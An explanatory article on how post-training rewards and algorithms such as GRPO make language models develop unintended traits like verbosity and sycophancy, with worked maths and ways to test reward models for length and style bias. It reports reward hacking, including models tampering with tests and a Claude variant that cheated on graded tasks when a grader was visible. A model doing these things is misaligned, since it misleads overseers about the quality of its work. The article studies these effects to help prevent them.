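# How post-training rewards give language models preferences nobody intended

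## What post-training rewards are and what an unintended preference is

Post-training is all the training a language model gets after it has learned to predict text. It turns a system that continues documents into one that answers questions and follows instructions. In much of post-training, a scorer grades the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This score is called the reward. It approximates what the developers want, but it can also favour things they never asked for.

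Length is a familiar example. Suppose a developer shows people pairs of answers, records which one they prefer, and rewards a model for writing answers like the preferred ones. If people pick the longer answer slightly more often, perhaps because it looks more thorough, the model's answers will tend to grow longer whether or not the extra text helps anyone. This happened with early chat models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on post-training, describes the growth in average length as a side effect of training on human preferences, "for marginal gains on preference rankings".

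### From examples to rewards

Pretraining doesn't teach a model what counts as a good answer. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, note that pretraining reinforces every token (a word or piece of a word) equally, whatever the quality of the text. Developers therefore begin post-training with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with answers worth copying and train the model to reproduce those answers. Along with the content of the answers, the model learns the habits of the people or models who wrote them.

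Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes its own answers, a scorer grades them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. People don't have to write example answers at this stage, and they don't decide in advance which features of an answer will change.

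The balance between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning has shifted. InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe became the standard, used about 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, human comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and another 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, according to Lambert. The training of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, centred on reinforcement learning. Its developers applied reinforcement learning to reasoning problems until the gains levelled off, used filtered output from the resulting model to build a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 samples, and then ran reinforcement learning again.

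Several developers have since split the work further. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* describes how, in 2026, they train separate specialists in mathematics, coding and other domains, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They then train one general model to match the specialists' token probabilities on text that the general model generates itself. Where developers do this, a reward can shape a final model that never trained on it directly. For example, if a reward made one specialist wordier, the general model can become wordier by imitating it.

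### Three kinds of scorer

Training uses a proxy reward, a score developers can compute, in place of the quality they care about. Three kinds of scorer are common, and each leaves a different gap between the score and that quality.

A reward model predicts which of two answers people, or an AI standing in for them, would prefer. In the usual method, which Wang and colleagues describe, labellers rank several answers to the same prompt, typically four to nine. Developers split each ranking into pairs and train the reward model to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts how likely a labeller is to choose one answer over the other. Reward models suit requests such as "explain opportunity cost", which have no answer key and require a grader to weigh clarity, accuracy and completeness.

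A reward model therefore measures the choices of a particular group of labellers, and those choices are noisy. In an early Anthropic study that Wang and colleagues summarise, researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. The team also split the comparison data in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a policy against the first model and used the second as a check. The two models' scores agreed early on but diverged at high reward, where the first model overrated the policy. A reward model can thus judge ordinary answers fairly well and still misjudge the answers that training against it produces. Newer reward models still have this problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured five high-quality ones and found persistent biases involving length, overconfidence and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts).

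A verifiable reward replaces the prediction with a check. One of Lambert's examples asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A short program extracts the final answer from the response and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs unit tests, which compare the code's output with known results. These checks measure whether an answer matches or a test passes, as a proxy for sound reasoning or working software.

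In practice the check often measures format as well as correctness, because the program has to find the answer before it can grade it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes rewards that add together a term for correctness and a term for the expected format. Simple rules can also reject a correct answer that the model wrote in an unexpected way, so some developers go back to using a model to judge whether two answers are equivalent. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, reports that this gave an average gain of 2.0% on science and mathematics tasks over a standard answer-checking program.

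A reward for correctness alone leaves most of the response unscored, even when the check is perfect. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that developers who can verify an answer still have to decide what to reward and by how much, since they may also care about style, consistency or the length of the reasoning.

A rubric reward scores responses to open-ended tasks against written criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes the reward as a weighted sum of the scores that an AI judge, a verifier or a reward model gives a response on each criterion. For a question about headaches, the criteria might include naming the likely causes and listing the warning signs that call for a doctor. The reward measures whether the judge thinks the response meets these criteria, as a proxy for whether it helps the person who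 asked. The judge can score a criterion wrongly, and even a judge that makes no mistakes can reward a bad response if the rubric leaves out something that matters. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies these two failures separately and stresses that rubric rewards "remain proxy objectives".

Large training runs mix these kinds of reward. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report for another model, describes a single stage that combines rules, reward models that output a score, and language models that write an evaluation. The developers reason that rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express, while models that write evaluations are harder to exploit but give more variable scores. Mixing rewards makes a habit harder to trace, because any of several scorers could have made it more common.

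### How one training step works

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is a popular algorithm for the reinforcement learning stage, particularly on reasoning tasks. In each step, the policy writes several responses to the same prompt, say eight, and the scorer grades each one. The algorithm uses the group's average score as a baseline and gives each response an advantage, which is how far above or below that average it scored. It then adjusts the policy's weights to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

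Suppose three of eight responses to the prime-number question correctly answer 77. The average score is 0.375, so each correct response has an advantage of 0.625 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.375. GRPO usually also divides these advantages by the spread of scores within the group. If all eight responses are correct, every score equals the average, so the group contributes nothing to the reward signal.

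Lambert explains that algorithms of this type apply the same advantage to every token in a response, so the update does not separate the words that raised the score from the words around them. Suppose the three correct responses also open with a compliment to the user. The update makes the compliment more likely along with the arithmetic. In a single group this is chance, and other groups will tend to cancel it out. But if compliments appear more often in high-scoring responses across thousands of prompts, the small increases add up.

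*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) calls this effect trait hitchhiking. A trait that the reward does not target increases or decreases because it occurs together with what the reward favours. A trait here is any measurable feature of a response, such as its length, a word it contains or its agreement with the user.

Many developers add a KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, compare its probabilities with the policy's, and subtract a penalty from the reward based on the difference. A setting called beta scales this penalty. A larger beta keeps the policy closer to the frozen copy, which leaves less room for changes that would increase reward.

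The penalty is strongest against outputs that the starting model would almost never produce, such as gibberish that happens to score well. It should give weaker protection against a habit the starting model already shows occasionally, such as adding an extra paragraph or a friendly opening, because making that habit more frequent adds relatively little penalty. Lambert notes that many reasoning recipes now switch the penalty off.

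### What counts as an unintended preference

An unintended preference is a tendency, increased by training on a reward, to produce some feature of output that the developers did not want. "Preference" here means a measurable tendency and does not imply that the model wishes for anything. Soubki and colleagues quantify it by scoring each response for the trait and averaging the scores over the model's outputs. For example, training gave a model a preference for long answers if its answers to a fixed set of prompts are longer on average than they were before that training, and the reward caused the increase.

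The comparison with the earlier model matters because a habit may come from pretraining or the fine-tuning examples, in which case rewriting the reward would address the wrong cause. Losing a habit counts too, since a model that hedges less often makes more unhedged claims.

Whether a trait is unwanted depends on what the developers are trying to achieve. Greater length was plainly a fault in early chat models, which grew wordier for little benefit. But in reasoning models, Lambert reports that longer outputs are associated with markedly better performance.

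Reward hacking, a related idea, means scoring high on the proxy reward without doing what the proxy was meant to measure. For example, Lambert's unit tests for a Fibonacci function check only the inputs 0, 1 and 10. A function that returned the right numbers for those three and nonsense for everything else would earn full reward. Fein and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any undesirable behaviour that a policy learns from a flawed reward model. By their definition, a policy that learns to write longer answers from a length-biased reward model shows both reward hacking and an unintended preference.

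An unintended preference can also arise when the reward has no flaw to exploit. Soubki and colleagues compare this to the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding in 1959. He selected only for tameness, and the foxes became tamer, but within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

Soubki and colleagues' experiment with a small language model is harder to classify. They rewarded the model only for correct answers to multiple-choice arithmetic questions, some of which came with another person's suggested answer. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. When they were right a quarter of the time or less, it did not. The researchers treat this as hitchhiking under a correctly specified reward. It also looks much like reward hacking, since the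 model can score by copying a fairly reliable hint instead of doing the arithmetic. The two are hard to separate here, but the distinction still helps in choosing a repair. A flawed scorer needs fixing, while an accurate one may need an extra term or different training prompts.

A model can develop an unintended preference without following a strategy, unlike some reward hacking, in which a model works out how its tests run and tampers with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes one way this happens: labellers tend to favour answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns this bias, and training on its scores amplifies it. The model also doesn't need any beliefs about its grader. This distinguishes an unintended preference from reward-seeking, where a model chooses its behaviour according to what it believes the grader will reward. The resulting behaviour may be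 serious, as when a model confirms a user's false belief, or harmless, like a habit of mentioning goblins in answers.

Before training, someone designing a reward has to work out which traits it will make more common. The designer then examines how answers are scored, including whether a learned reward model favours length or style for their own sake, where a rubric and its judge can go wrong, and how rewarding correct answers affects the reasoning left unscored. If answers are getting too long, the designer also has to decide whether a length penalty is worth its side effects. Once a model has been trained, the designer tries to find out which reward produced an odd verbal habit, and whether training has also changed more substantive behaviour, such as how readily the model agrees, how confident it sounds and whether it tailors its answers to its grader. Finally, the designer corrects the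 reward and shows that the correction removed the unwanted trait without pushing training towards another one.

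## Working out what a reward will make more common

A reward can raise a trait by four routes, and one trait may take several of them at once.

The scorer may reward the trait itself. For example, a reward model may give longer answers higher scores whatever they contain, and a rubric with a criterion such as "acknowledges the user's feelings" directly rewards sympathetic phrases.

A trait may become more common because it tends to appear alongside what is rewarded. For instance, if a model's correct solutions tend to include an arithmetic check, rewarding correct solutions will make the check more common, along with any stock phrase that introduces it.

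The training loss may give some responses more weight than others. GRPO, for example, divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's scores. When one response in eight is correct, this raises its advantage from 0.875 to about 2.6, but when four are correct, it raises theirs only from 0.5 to 1. Training therefore gives more weight to habits that appear mainly when the model solves a hard problem. Some versions of the loss also average over the tokens in each response, which penalizes each token less in a long wrong answer than in a short one.

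Finally, the trait may spread to settings where no scorer rewarded it. A model that learns to reassure people in medical conversations might start reassuring them about their tax returns. Small verbal habits, such as frequently mentioning creatures, can spread this way too.

The right fix depends on how the reward makes a trait more common. For instance, removing a length bias from a reward model won't stop answers from getting longer if correct answers already tend to be longer.

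### How far a bonus can push a trait

When training includes a KL penalty, the policy that maximises the reward minus the penalty has an exact formula. If the scorer favours a trait, a designer can use this formula to calculate how common the trait would become if training reached that optimum.

Take a single prompt. Let p₀(y) be the starting model's probability of giving response y, p(y) the policy's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximise

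J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log[p(y) / p₀(y)]

where both sums run over all possible responses. The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence from the starting model. Now define another distribution, q, by reweighting the starting model according to reward:

q(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this definition gives r(y) = β log[q(y)/p₀(y)] + β log Z. Substituting that into the objective cancels p₀ and leaves

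J(p) = β log Z − β Σ p(y) log[p(y) / q(y)]

The remaining sum is the KL divergence between p and q, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match. The best policy is therefore q, which is the starting model's probabilities multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled to sum to 1.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that, by this standard result, multiplying every reward by some number has the same effect as dividing beta by it. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies, because one spaces its scores further apart. Adding the same amount to the reward for every response to a prompt doesn't change the policy.

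Suppose 2% of the starting model's responses open with a compliment, the reward model adds 0.3 to the score of any response that does, and compliments are independent of everything else that affects the reward. The formula then multiplies the starting odds of a compliment, 0.02/0.98 or about 0.020, by exp(0.3/β). With β at 0.1, the multiplier is e³, about 20, which raises the odds to 0.41 and the share of responses that open with a compliment to 29%. With β at 0.05, the multiplier is e⁶, about 403, and the share reaches 89%.

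The effect of a 0.3 bonus therefore depends on beta. At a beta of 0.1, the bonus would have to be less than about 0.17 to keep the compliments below 10%. A rarer trait is safer, but not by much once beta is small. With the 0.3 bonus, a trait that starts in 0.1% of responses reaches only 2% at a beta of 0.1, but 29% at 0.05.

A large enough difference in reward will overcome any fixed beta and produce a takeover. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves a version of this for whole reasoning strategies. When the best strategy's lead in reward over the runner-up is large enough relative to beta, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on that strategy. If developers switch the penalty off, no balance point remains, and a trait with an independent bonus keeps becoming more common for as long as training acts on it.

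### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

A bonus for compliments is a small example of Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), illustrates the same danger with the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he wished for and lost his food, water and daughter as a result.

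The classic measurement for language models comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022). The researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead of human judgments, which would have been too expensive to collect at every stage of training. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell.

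"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" fits simple curves to the rise and fall of the gold score as optimization against the proxy continues. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. For best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and the proxy picks the highest-scoring one, the gold score followed d(a − b·d), where a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. This curve peaks at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, the fit was d(a − b·log d). Larger proxy models gave higher peaks. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given d, so in these experiments it worked much like stopping training early.

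The formula for the optimum helps explain the shape of these curves. Lowering beta moves probability towards the responses the proxy scores highest. At first, most of those responses are better, but as beta falls further, more of them score well because the proxy overrates them.

Gao and colleagues kept each proxy fixed during optimisation, but developers often edit a reward once they find a bias in it. Later work by Lamparth and colleagues shows that optimisation can then shift to another bias that correlates with the one removed.

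Test scores can also rise and then fall during training without a learned reward model. Huang and colleagues trained two families of models on verifiable rewards with GRPO, two of its variants, and two versions with an added penalty for moving away from the starting model. With all five methods, accuracy on a mathematics competition improved for a while and then dropped abruptly. They attribute the drop to the loss of alternative reasoning strategies, whereas the fall in Gao's curves came from errors in a proxy. So a falling test score alone doesn't show that the scorer is flawed.

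### How a trait rises without a reward

Over-optimisation involves errors in the scorer. But a trait can also become more common when the scorer is accurate and gives the trait no weight. Soubki and colleagues describe this with a short piece of algebra from evolutionary biology.

Let s(y) be the trait score of response y. It might be the number of words in the response, or simply 1 if the response contains a compliment and 0 if it doesn't. Let T be the average trait score over the model's responses. A training step changes the probability of each response from p(y) to p′(y). The ratio w(y) = p′(y)/p(y) is the response's weight, so a weight of 1.2 means that the response has become 20% more likely. The change in the average trait score is

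T′ − T = Σ p(y) w(y) s(y) − Σ p(y) s(y) = E[ws] − E[s]

where E means the average over responses from the old policy. The new probabilities must add up to 1, so the average weight E[w] is exactly 1. Multiplying the last term by E[w] therefore leaves it unchanged, and

T′ − T = E[ws] − E[w]E[s] = Cov(w, s)

A trait's average changes by the covariance between the trait and the factor by which each response's probability changed. The average rises if responses with more of the trait tend to gain probability. This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. The full equation has a second term for changes in the same response's trait score between checkpoints. That term is zero for any trait a developer can measure from the text, such as word count, because the text of a given response doesn't change.

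Suppose a model gives four responses to a prompt, each with probability 25%. Three are correct and one is wrong. Training on correctness multiplies the probability of each correct response by 1.2 and that of the wrong one by 0.4, so the probabilities still sum to 100%. Two of the correct responses contain a bulleted list, so lists appear in 50% of responses before the update. Afterwards, those two responses each have a probability of 30%, so lists appear in 60% of responses, even though the score didn't depend on formatting. If one of the lists had been in the wrong response instead, the share would have fallen to 40%.

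In this example, the reward stops making lists more common once the wrong response has disappeared, because the other three responses all earn the same reward. If those three keep equal shares, lists settle at two thirds of responses.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and beta is small. By the formula for the optimum, the odds of an unrewarded trait are then multiplied by the accuracy of responses with the trait divided by the accuracy of responses without it. In the example, those accuracies are 100% and 50%, so the odds double. If they were 60% and 50%, the odds would rise by a factor of only 1.2, however small beta became. A direct bonus for the trait can raise its odds without limit as beta shrinks.

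The ceiling rests on the assumptions that training can adjust each response separately and that it treats equally good responses equally. Huang and colleagues give a reason to doubt the second. They prove that, under typical settings, GRPO and its variants progressively concentrate probability on a single strategy for each problem. If that strategy happens to be the one that comes with lists, nearly every response could end up with lists, even though the abandoned strategies were just as correct.

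### Two tests of hitchhiking

Soubki and colleagues first tried the idea on a policy small enough to write out in full, with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. Every response had a hidden quality that set its chance of earning a reward. They then assigned a yes-or-no trait to each response, varying how common the trait was and how closely it tracked quality. The reward never depended on the trait. They ran 2,000 GRPO updates with no KL penalty.

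The trait rose when it correlated positively with quality and fell when it correlated negatively, while the reward followed the same path in every condition. Changing the correlation was therefore enough to reverse the trait's direction. The Price equation reproduced the trait curves almost perfectly, but this adds little, because the researchers could calculate every probability exactly and so the equation had to match.

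Their second test is the arithmetic experiment in which Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model by current standards, learned to copy other people's suggested answers. The model answered four-option questions such as (36 + 22) × 6, and the prompt included a suggestion like "My guess is B". The suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time in separate runs, and control runs had no suggestions. Each run had 100 updates, and each update used 16 new questions with eight responses per question. The researchers repeated every condition three times.

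Copying was measured on 512 fixed questions, each shown to the model with two different wrong suggestions. The score is how often the model chose a particular wrong option when the prompt suggested it, minus how often it chose that same option when the prompt suggested the other. A model that ignores suggestions scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1. The subtraction keeps a preference for a particular letter, such as B, from being counted as copying.

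Copying became common only in the runs where the suggestions were right at least half the time. In every condition, the sum of the Price equation estimates over training was within 0.033 of the measured change.

The split between 25% and 50% makes sense because random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time. A model that can't do the sum therefore gains nothing by following a suggestion that is right 25% of the time, but doubles its score by following one that is right 50% of the time. The model also had at most 16 tokens for its response, which left little room to work the problem out. The researchers tested no rates between 25% and 50%, so the experiment doesn't show how small an advantage over guessing would be enough.

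The result also exceeds the ceiling described above, which makes the arithmetic experiment as much an example of a habit spreading as of one hitchhiking. Copying a wrong suggestion is never correct, so if training could set the policy for each question separately, copying would disappear on questions with wrong suggestions. It rose to nearly 100% on them because all the questions share one set of weights, and what the model learned from correct suggestions carried over to wrong ones.

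### How habits spread to other prompts

The mechanism lies in the way an update works. Training on one response changes weights that the model also uses for many others. Huang and colleagues write this as a simple approximation. Let U(i) be the gradient of the log-probability of response i, meaning the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that response more likely. After an update on response j, with advantage A(j) and learning rate η, the log-probability of response i changes by about

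η A(j) U(i)·U(j)

When the directions U(i) and U(j) are similar, their dot product U(i)·U(j) is positive, and reinforcing one response makes the other more likely too. Huang and colleagues compared correct solutions to the same mathematics problem and found much stronger positive links between pairs that used the same method than between pairs that used different methods. The algebra applies equally to responses to different prompts.

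How far a rewarded behavior will spread is hard to predict from the reward alone, because it depends on how similarly the model represents different tasks. Experiments have found both wide and narrow spread. OpenAI researchers added a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and fairness to an ordinary reinforcement learning run. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on tests of reward hacking and deception unrelated to health. The developers wanted these good habits to spread, but bad habits can spread through the same mechanism.

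In an experiment at Anthropic, a bad habit spread less widely, mostly to other tasks that looked graded. Researchers trained a version of Claude on the most flawed training environments they could find, and it learned to cheat on graded tasks. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, it did no worse than the regular model on alignment tests that involved no hacking, benchmarks or grading, and it still refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it could be drawn into this kind of misbehaviour when the prompt said that a grader would score the response and the grader was clearly visible.

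These two cases differ in too many ways to yield a general rule. They do suggest looking for spread on prompts outside the subject of training and in versions of the same prompt with and without signs of a grader.

### What a designer can forecast

The Price equation can't forecast an update's effects without a further assumption about how the policy will move. Its weights compare the policy before and after the update, so nobody can calculate them until the update has happened. For this reason, Soubki and colleagues call the equation an accounting mechanism.

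The simplest assumption is that a small update changes each response's probability in proportion to its advantage, so that w = 1 + kA for some constant k. The Price equation then becomes

T′ − T = k·Cov(A, s)

and a designer can estimate the covariance before training, using responses from the starting model. The four-response example already fits this pattern. Its correct responses have an advantage of 0.25 and the wrong one has −0.75, so setting k to 0.8 produces the weights of 1.2 and 0.4.

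Covariances add, so the pressure on a trait can be divided among the parts of a reward. Suppose the designer adds a reward model's score to the score for correctness. The two correct responses with lists get 0.2 and 0 from the reward model, the correct one without a list gets 0.4, and the wrong one gets 0.2. The covariance with lists is 0.125 for correctness and −0.05 for the reward model's score. The total is 0.075, so the same update would raise lists from 50% to 56% rather than 60%. The reward model's score discourages lists, which someone who looked only at the final rise would miss.

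*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, proposes a formal framework for measuring such pressures, called Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to identify which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause. The researchers report testing it across several reinforcement learning pipelines. Like the Price equation, it addresses why a trait changed, which is a separate question from whether measurements early in a run predict how the trait will change later.

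Estimates of these covariances should come from comparing responses to the same prompt, as GRPO does. Long answers may score worse across a whole dataset simply because models write more on hard problems and get more of them wrong. On any one of those problems, longer attempts may still succeed more often, in which case training will favour length.

Another experiment by Soubki and colleagues gives some support for forecasting from the starting model. They trained a two-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics problems and tracked 15 features of its internal activity, chosen before training: five that correlated with correct answers, five that correlated with wrong ones and five that were roughly neutral. Over 20 updates, the first group generally became more active, the second generally became less active, and the neutral features mostly stayed near their starting levels. The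 initial correlation predicted the direction of change but not its size. Most of the change happened in the first three to five updates, while accuracy kept improving after that, so checks that began late in the run would have missed it.

Those results came from training only the layers above the one where the researchers measured the features. When they trained every layer, one feature that had correlated with correct answers became less active because the same text now produced a weaker signal inside the model. Length and wording avoid this problem because they are measured in the text itself.

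Forecasts also become unreliable quickly. In the version with every layer trained, the researchers tried to estimate the change over the first three updates from samples of the original policy. The policy had changed so much that 512 of these samples were about as informative as 6 to 12 from the updated policy. A designer can trust an early estimate for the next few steps, but needs new samples after that.

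For longer forecasts, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a formula from population genetics. Under GRPO, a behaviour gains weight in each batch in proportion to its frequency times its average advantage. If a fraction f of responses show the behaviour, and they score g standard deviations above the others in their group, their average advantage is (1 − f)g, so the gain is proportional to f(1 − f)g. At 50% prevalence f(1 − f) is 0.25, and at 2% it is about 0.02. For the same g, a behaviour at 2% therefore gains weight about 13 times more slowly at first than one at 50%.

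This is largely why training usually stops short of the optimum. The compliment that would eventually appear in 89% of responses may be barely more common at the end of a short run than at the start. Extending the run can then make it suddenly more common, even though the reward hasn't changed.

The Beam developers compared predicted and actual gains across 318 post-training runs. They report that prevalence after fine-tuning and this advantage together predicted changes in behaviour better than prevalence alone. But the comparison covers parts of the reward aimed at particular principles, which are behaviours the developers were rewarding on purpose. Hitchhiking traits are probably harder to predict, since their advantage depends on a correlation that can change as the model learns.

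Starting prevalence also matters because a trait that never appears in the sampled responses can't receive an advantage. In the behavioural selection model from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, the outcome depends on both how strongly training selects a pattern and how likely the pattern was beforehand. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes a similar point, that exploration determines which responses the reward can evaluate. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports evidence consistent with this from reasoning tasks, where reinforcement learning mostly selected among strategies already present in the pretraining data and sometimes matched different strategies to different problems.

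Whether a rare habit appears during training depends on the size of the run. Soubki and colleagues sampled 12,800 responses in each arithmetic run. A habit that occurs once in a million responses would have about a 1% chance of appearing in a run of that size, but would appear about a hundred times in a run with a hundred million responses. A rare habit can also become common if it earns reward on many kinds of task. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking could start out very unlikely and still dominate after training if the training tasks were diverse enough.

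Before a reinforcement learning run, a designer can sample several responses per prompt from the starting model, score them for the traits of concern, and calculate how each part of the reward varies with each trait. The number of samples should depend on the rarest trait that matters. In the experiment with 512 prompts, 64 samples per update were enough to track the trait closely, but a habit found in 2% of responses would appear only about once in 64 samples.

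## Testing a learned reward model for length and style biases

Sampling from the starting model shows which traits tend to accompany high scores. When a learned reward model assigns those scores, a designer also needs to know whether a trait raises the score by itself. Length and formatting are the first traits to test, because a neural network can detect them much more easily than it can check a fact.

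### How a skew in the data becomes a bonus

Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. For two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt, it says

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the labellers' recorded choices become as probable as possible.

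Suppose labellers compare many pairs of equally good answers and choose the longer one 55% of the time. The formula also gives 55% when the longer answer scores log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, higher than the shorter one. The reward model that best fits these choices therefore gives longer answers a bonus of about 0.2, although nobody asked for length.

Optimisation then magnifies this bonus, as it did the 0.3 bonus for compliments. If half of the starting model's answers are long, the best policy's share of long answers is 55% at a beta of 1, which matches the labellers' 55%, but it rises to 88% at 0.1 and 98% at 0.05.

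A reward model can learn to favour longer answers even if labellers don't care about length. Suppose labellers care only about whether an answer includes a safety warning, and longer answers include one more often. Adding points for length wouldn't help a reward model that recognised warnings perfectly, but it can help one that often misses them to predict the labellers' choices.

### Why comparisons can't separate padding from substance

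If the longer answer in every pair is also the more complete one, a reward model that scores completeness and one that scores word count will predict the same winners, no matter how many pairs are collected. To tell the two models apart, the data would need pairs in which a short, complete answer beats a long, padded one.

Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the true reward doesn't depend on it, on average, once the prompt and the response's other features are known. Applying this definition requires knowing the true reward, but a comparison records only which answer won. Whether a feature counts as spurious also depends on which other features are included. For example, length may look relevant only because nobody has measured completeness.

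High accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't rule out length or style biases. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds used in pretraining and fine-tuning. The models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, but when each picked the best of 16 answers, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time, both for summaries and for assistant conversations.

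### Testing a reward model step by step

The designer can start by correlating score with length, again among responses to the same prompt. They can sample 64 responses per prompt, calculate the correlation for each prompt and average the results. With a learned reward model, there is a further reason not to compare scores across prompts. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves all the Bradley–Terry predictions unchanged, so a score of 3 on one prompt needn't mean a better answer than a score of 1 on another.

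The same samples can be used to test other features that a program can count. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) count characters, bold markers, paragraph breaks and exclamation marks.

Pooling responses across prompts can even give the correlation between reward and length the wrong sign. Fein and colleagues found that scores from an Allen Institute for AI reward model had a correlation of 0.37 with length across a whole benchmark, but the correlation averaged −0.06 within sets of 64 responses to the same prompt. The two figures come from different prompts and correlation formulas, so their sizes aren't directly comparable, but a designer who saw only the pooled figure might have penalised length for no reason.

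Another quick check is to use a benchmark with known winners and compare the reward model's accuracy when the better answer is longer with its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. Shinoda and colleagues did this for FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3. It picked the better answer 95% of the time when that answer was longer, but only 78% of the time when it was shorter. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap, since a model with two billion parameters scored about 89% on the shorter winners and one with 70 billion scored 96%.

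The next test uses pairs of responses that differ in only one feature. Such pairs are easy to make for bold text, because a program can delete the markers and leave every word in place. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) made 200 pairs per feature by removing the feature from responses that contained it. An unbiased reward model should score each version higher about half the time. With 200 pairs, chance can move the result by about seven percentage points either way, so 55% would be weak evidence of bias.

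Length is harder to isolate because adding words usually adds content. A designer can instead hold correctness fixed by writing a short and a long version of the same correct answer, then checking how often the reward model scores each above a wrong one.

The third step is to compare the score gap with human judgement. The two answers below use the same words, and the scores are illustrative.

| Response to "How do I descale a kettle?" | Illustrative score |
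|---|---|
| Fill it with equal parts water and vinegar. Boil it. Leave it for an hour. Rinse it twice. (one paragraph) | 1.3 |
| The same four sentences as a numbered list | 2.1 |

A reward gap of 0.8 means the model predicts that people will choose the list 69% of the time. Suppose people shown many pairs like this choose the list 60% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.4. Then about half of the model's bonus for the list reflects what people want, and the rest is bias.

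This conversion only makes sense if the reward model's gaps generally predict human choices reasonably well, so the designer should check that on ordinary pairs first. Raw gaps can't be compared between reward models. On one benchmark, Fein and colleagues found that the average gap between preferred and rejected answers ranged from 0.005 to about 20 across models.

Finally, the designer has the reward model choose the best of many answers to each prompt, then compares the selected answers with randomly chosen ones from the same sets, looking at length, formatting and, where possible, correctness. If 10% of the starting model's answers contain a table, a set of 64 will almost always include at least one, so a reward model that always ranks tables first would select an answer with a table for nearly every prompt.

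Picking the best of n answers by reward score takes less compute than training and can preview its effects, but it shifts the model's outputs only mildly. According to a bound that Eisenstein and colleagues cite, it moves the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.2 for 64 answers. Reinforcement learning can move the distribution further and may expose faults that selection does not.

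A second reward model can help judge the selected answers, provided it comes from a different pretraining run. In the same experiments, reward models that shared a pretraining run with the one that selected the answers overrated them, while reward models from other runs scored them much lower. Larger models showed the same gap.

### Early evidence that length drove the reward

*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and found that they learned to write longer summaries. Adjusting for length reduced how often people preferred these summaries to the reference ones by about five percentage points. People still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time, so length explained only part of the improvement.

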